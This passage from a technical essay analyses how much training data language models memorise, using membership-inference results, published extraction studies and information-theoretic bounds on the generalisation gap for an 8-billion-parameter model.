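The attack's success is measured by the probability that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With one training pass over the usual 20 tokens per parameter, this probability stayed below 0.7 for every model size. For a model with 44 million parameters, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when training made two passes over half as much text.

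One model had 140 million parameters and was trained on 7 million documents. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 72 bits about each document, but the attack's success rate at identifying training documents was only 0.683. If the attack's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that corresponds to less than 0.1 bits of the one bit needed to tell whether a document was in the training set. A stronger attack might find more, and the weights may contain information that does not show up in the loss.

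Documents vary widely around this average. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted models with passages from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They estimate that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, memorises at least 1% of its 825-gigabyte training set. That is about 8 gigabytes of text, three times what 3.6 bits per parameter would allow. The figures are compatible because a model needs to store only what it cannot predict, and repeated passages only once. Carlini and colleagues found that models were much more likely to reproduce passages that were repeated often in the training data.

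Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, and it generated a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words. A few memorised books hardly affect the average generalisation gap, just as one memorised image in 50,000 hardly affects it.

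### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

Current language models train on far more text than they could store. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 128 billion bits, so I(W;S) is at most 8.9 · 10¹⁰ nats. If the weights held 3.6 bits of information per parameter, I(W;S) would be 2.0 · 10¹⁰ nats.

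The table gives the resulting bounds on the average gap, √(I(W;S)/(2n)), for a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong.

| Information in the weights | n = 15 trillion tokens | n = 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.03 | 0.8 |

The theorem does not justify the figures in the first column, because it requires independent examples and tokens are not independent. Documents come closer to being independent, although websites copy and quote one another. With documents as the examples, only one figure, 1.7, rests on a proven limit on the information, and that bound is vacuous.

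The assumed document length does not change this conclusion. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports average document lengths of 477 to 1,235 tokens for seven collections of web text. Across these lengths, the bound for 16 bits per parameter ranges from 1.2 to 1.9, and the figure for 3.6 bits per parameter ranges from 0.56 to 0.91.

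The figures in the second row are not guarantees, because a guarantee requires an upper bound on I(W;S) and the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on what the weights can hold. That capacity is also extrapolated from models at most one four-hundredth of this size, trained on random strings. With 1,000-token documents, the bound becomes vacuous at 5.4 bits per parameter, well below the 16 bits available. Even if 3.6 bits were a true upper limit, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about a quadrillion tokens, 67 times as many as the model was trained on.

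With a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, this model could store about 1.9 bits per document if it divided the space evenly. It therefore cannot have memorised most of its training text word for word. The bound on the generalisation gap is still weak, because it takes a square root, so even 1.9 bits per document allows a gap of up to 0.8.

The generalisation gap compares the loss on the training documents with the loss on new documents from the same mixture of sources. When people ask whether a language model generalises, they usually mean whether it can solve problems unlike any in its training data, such as a new kind of mathematical question. Those problems come from a different distribution, so the theorem does not cover them, and a small gap would not guarantee that the model can solve them.
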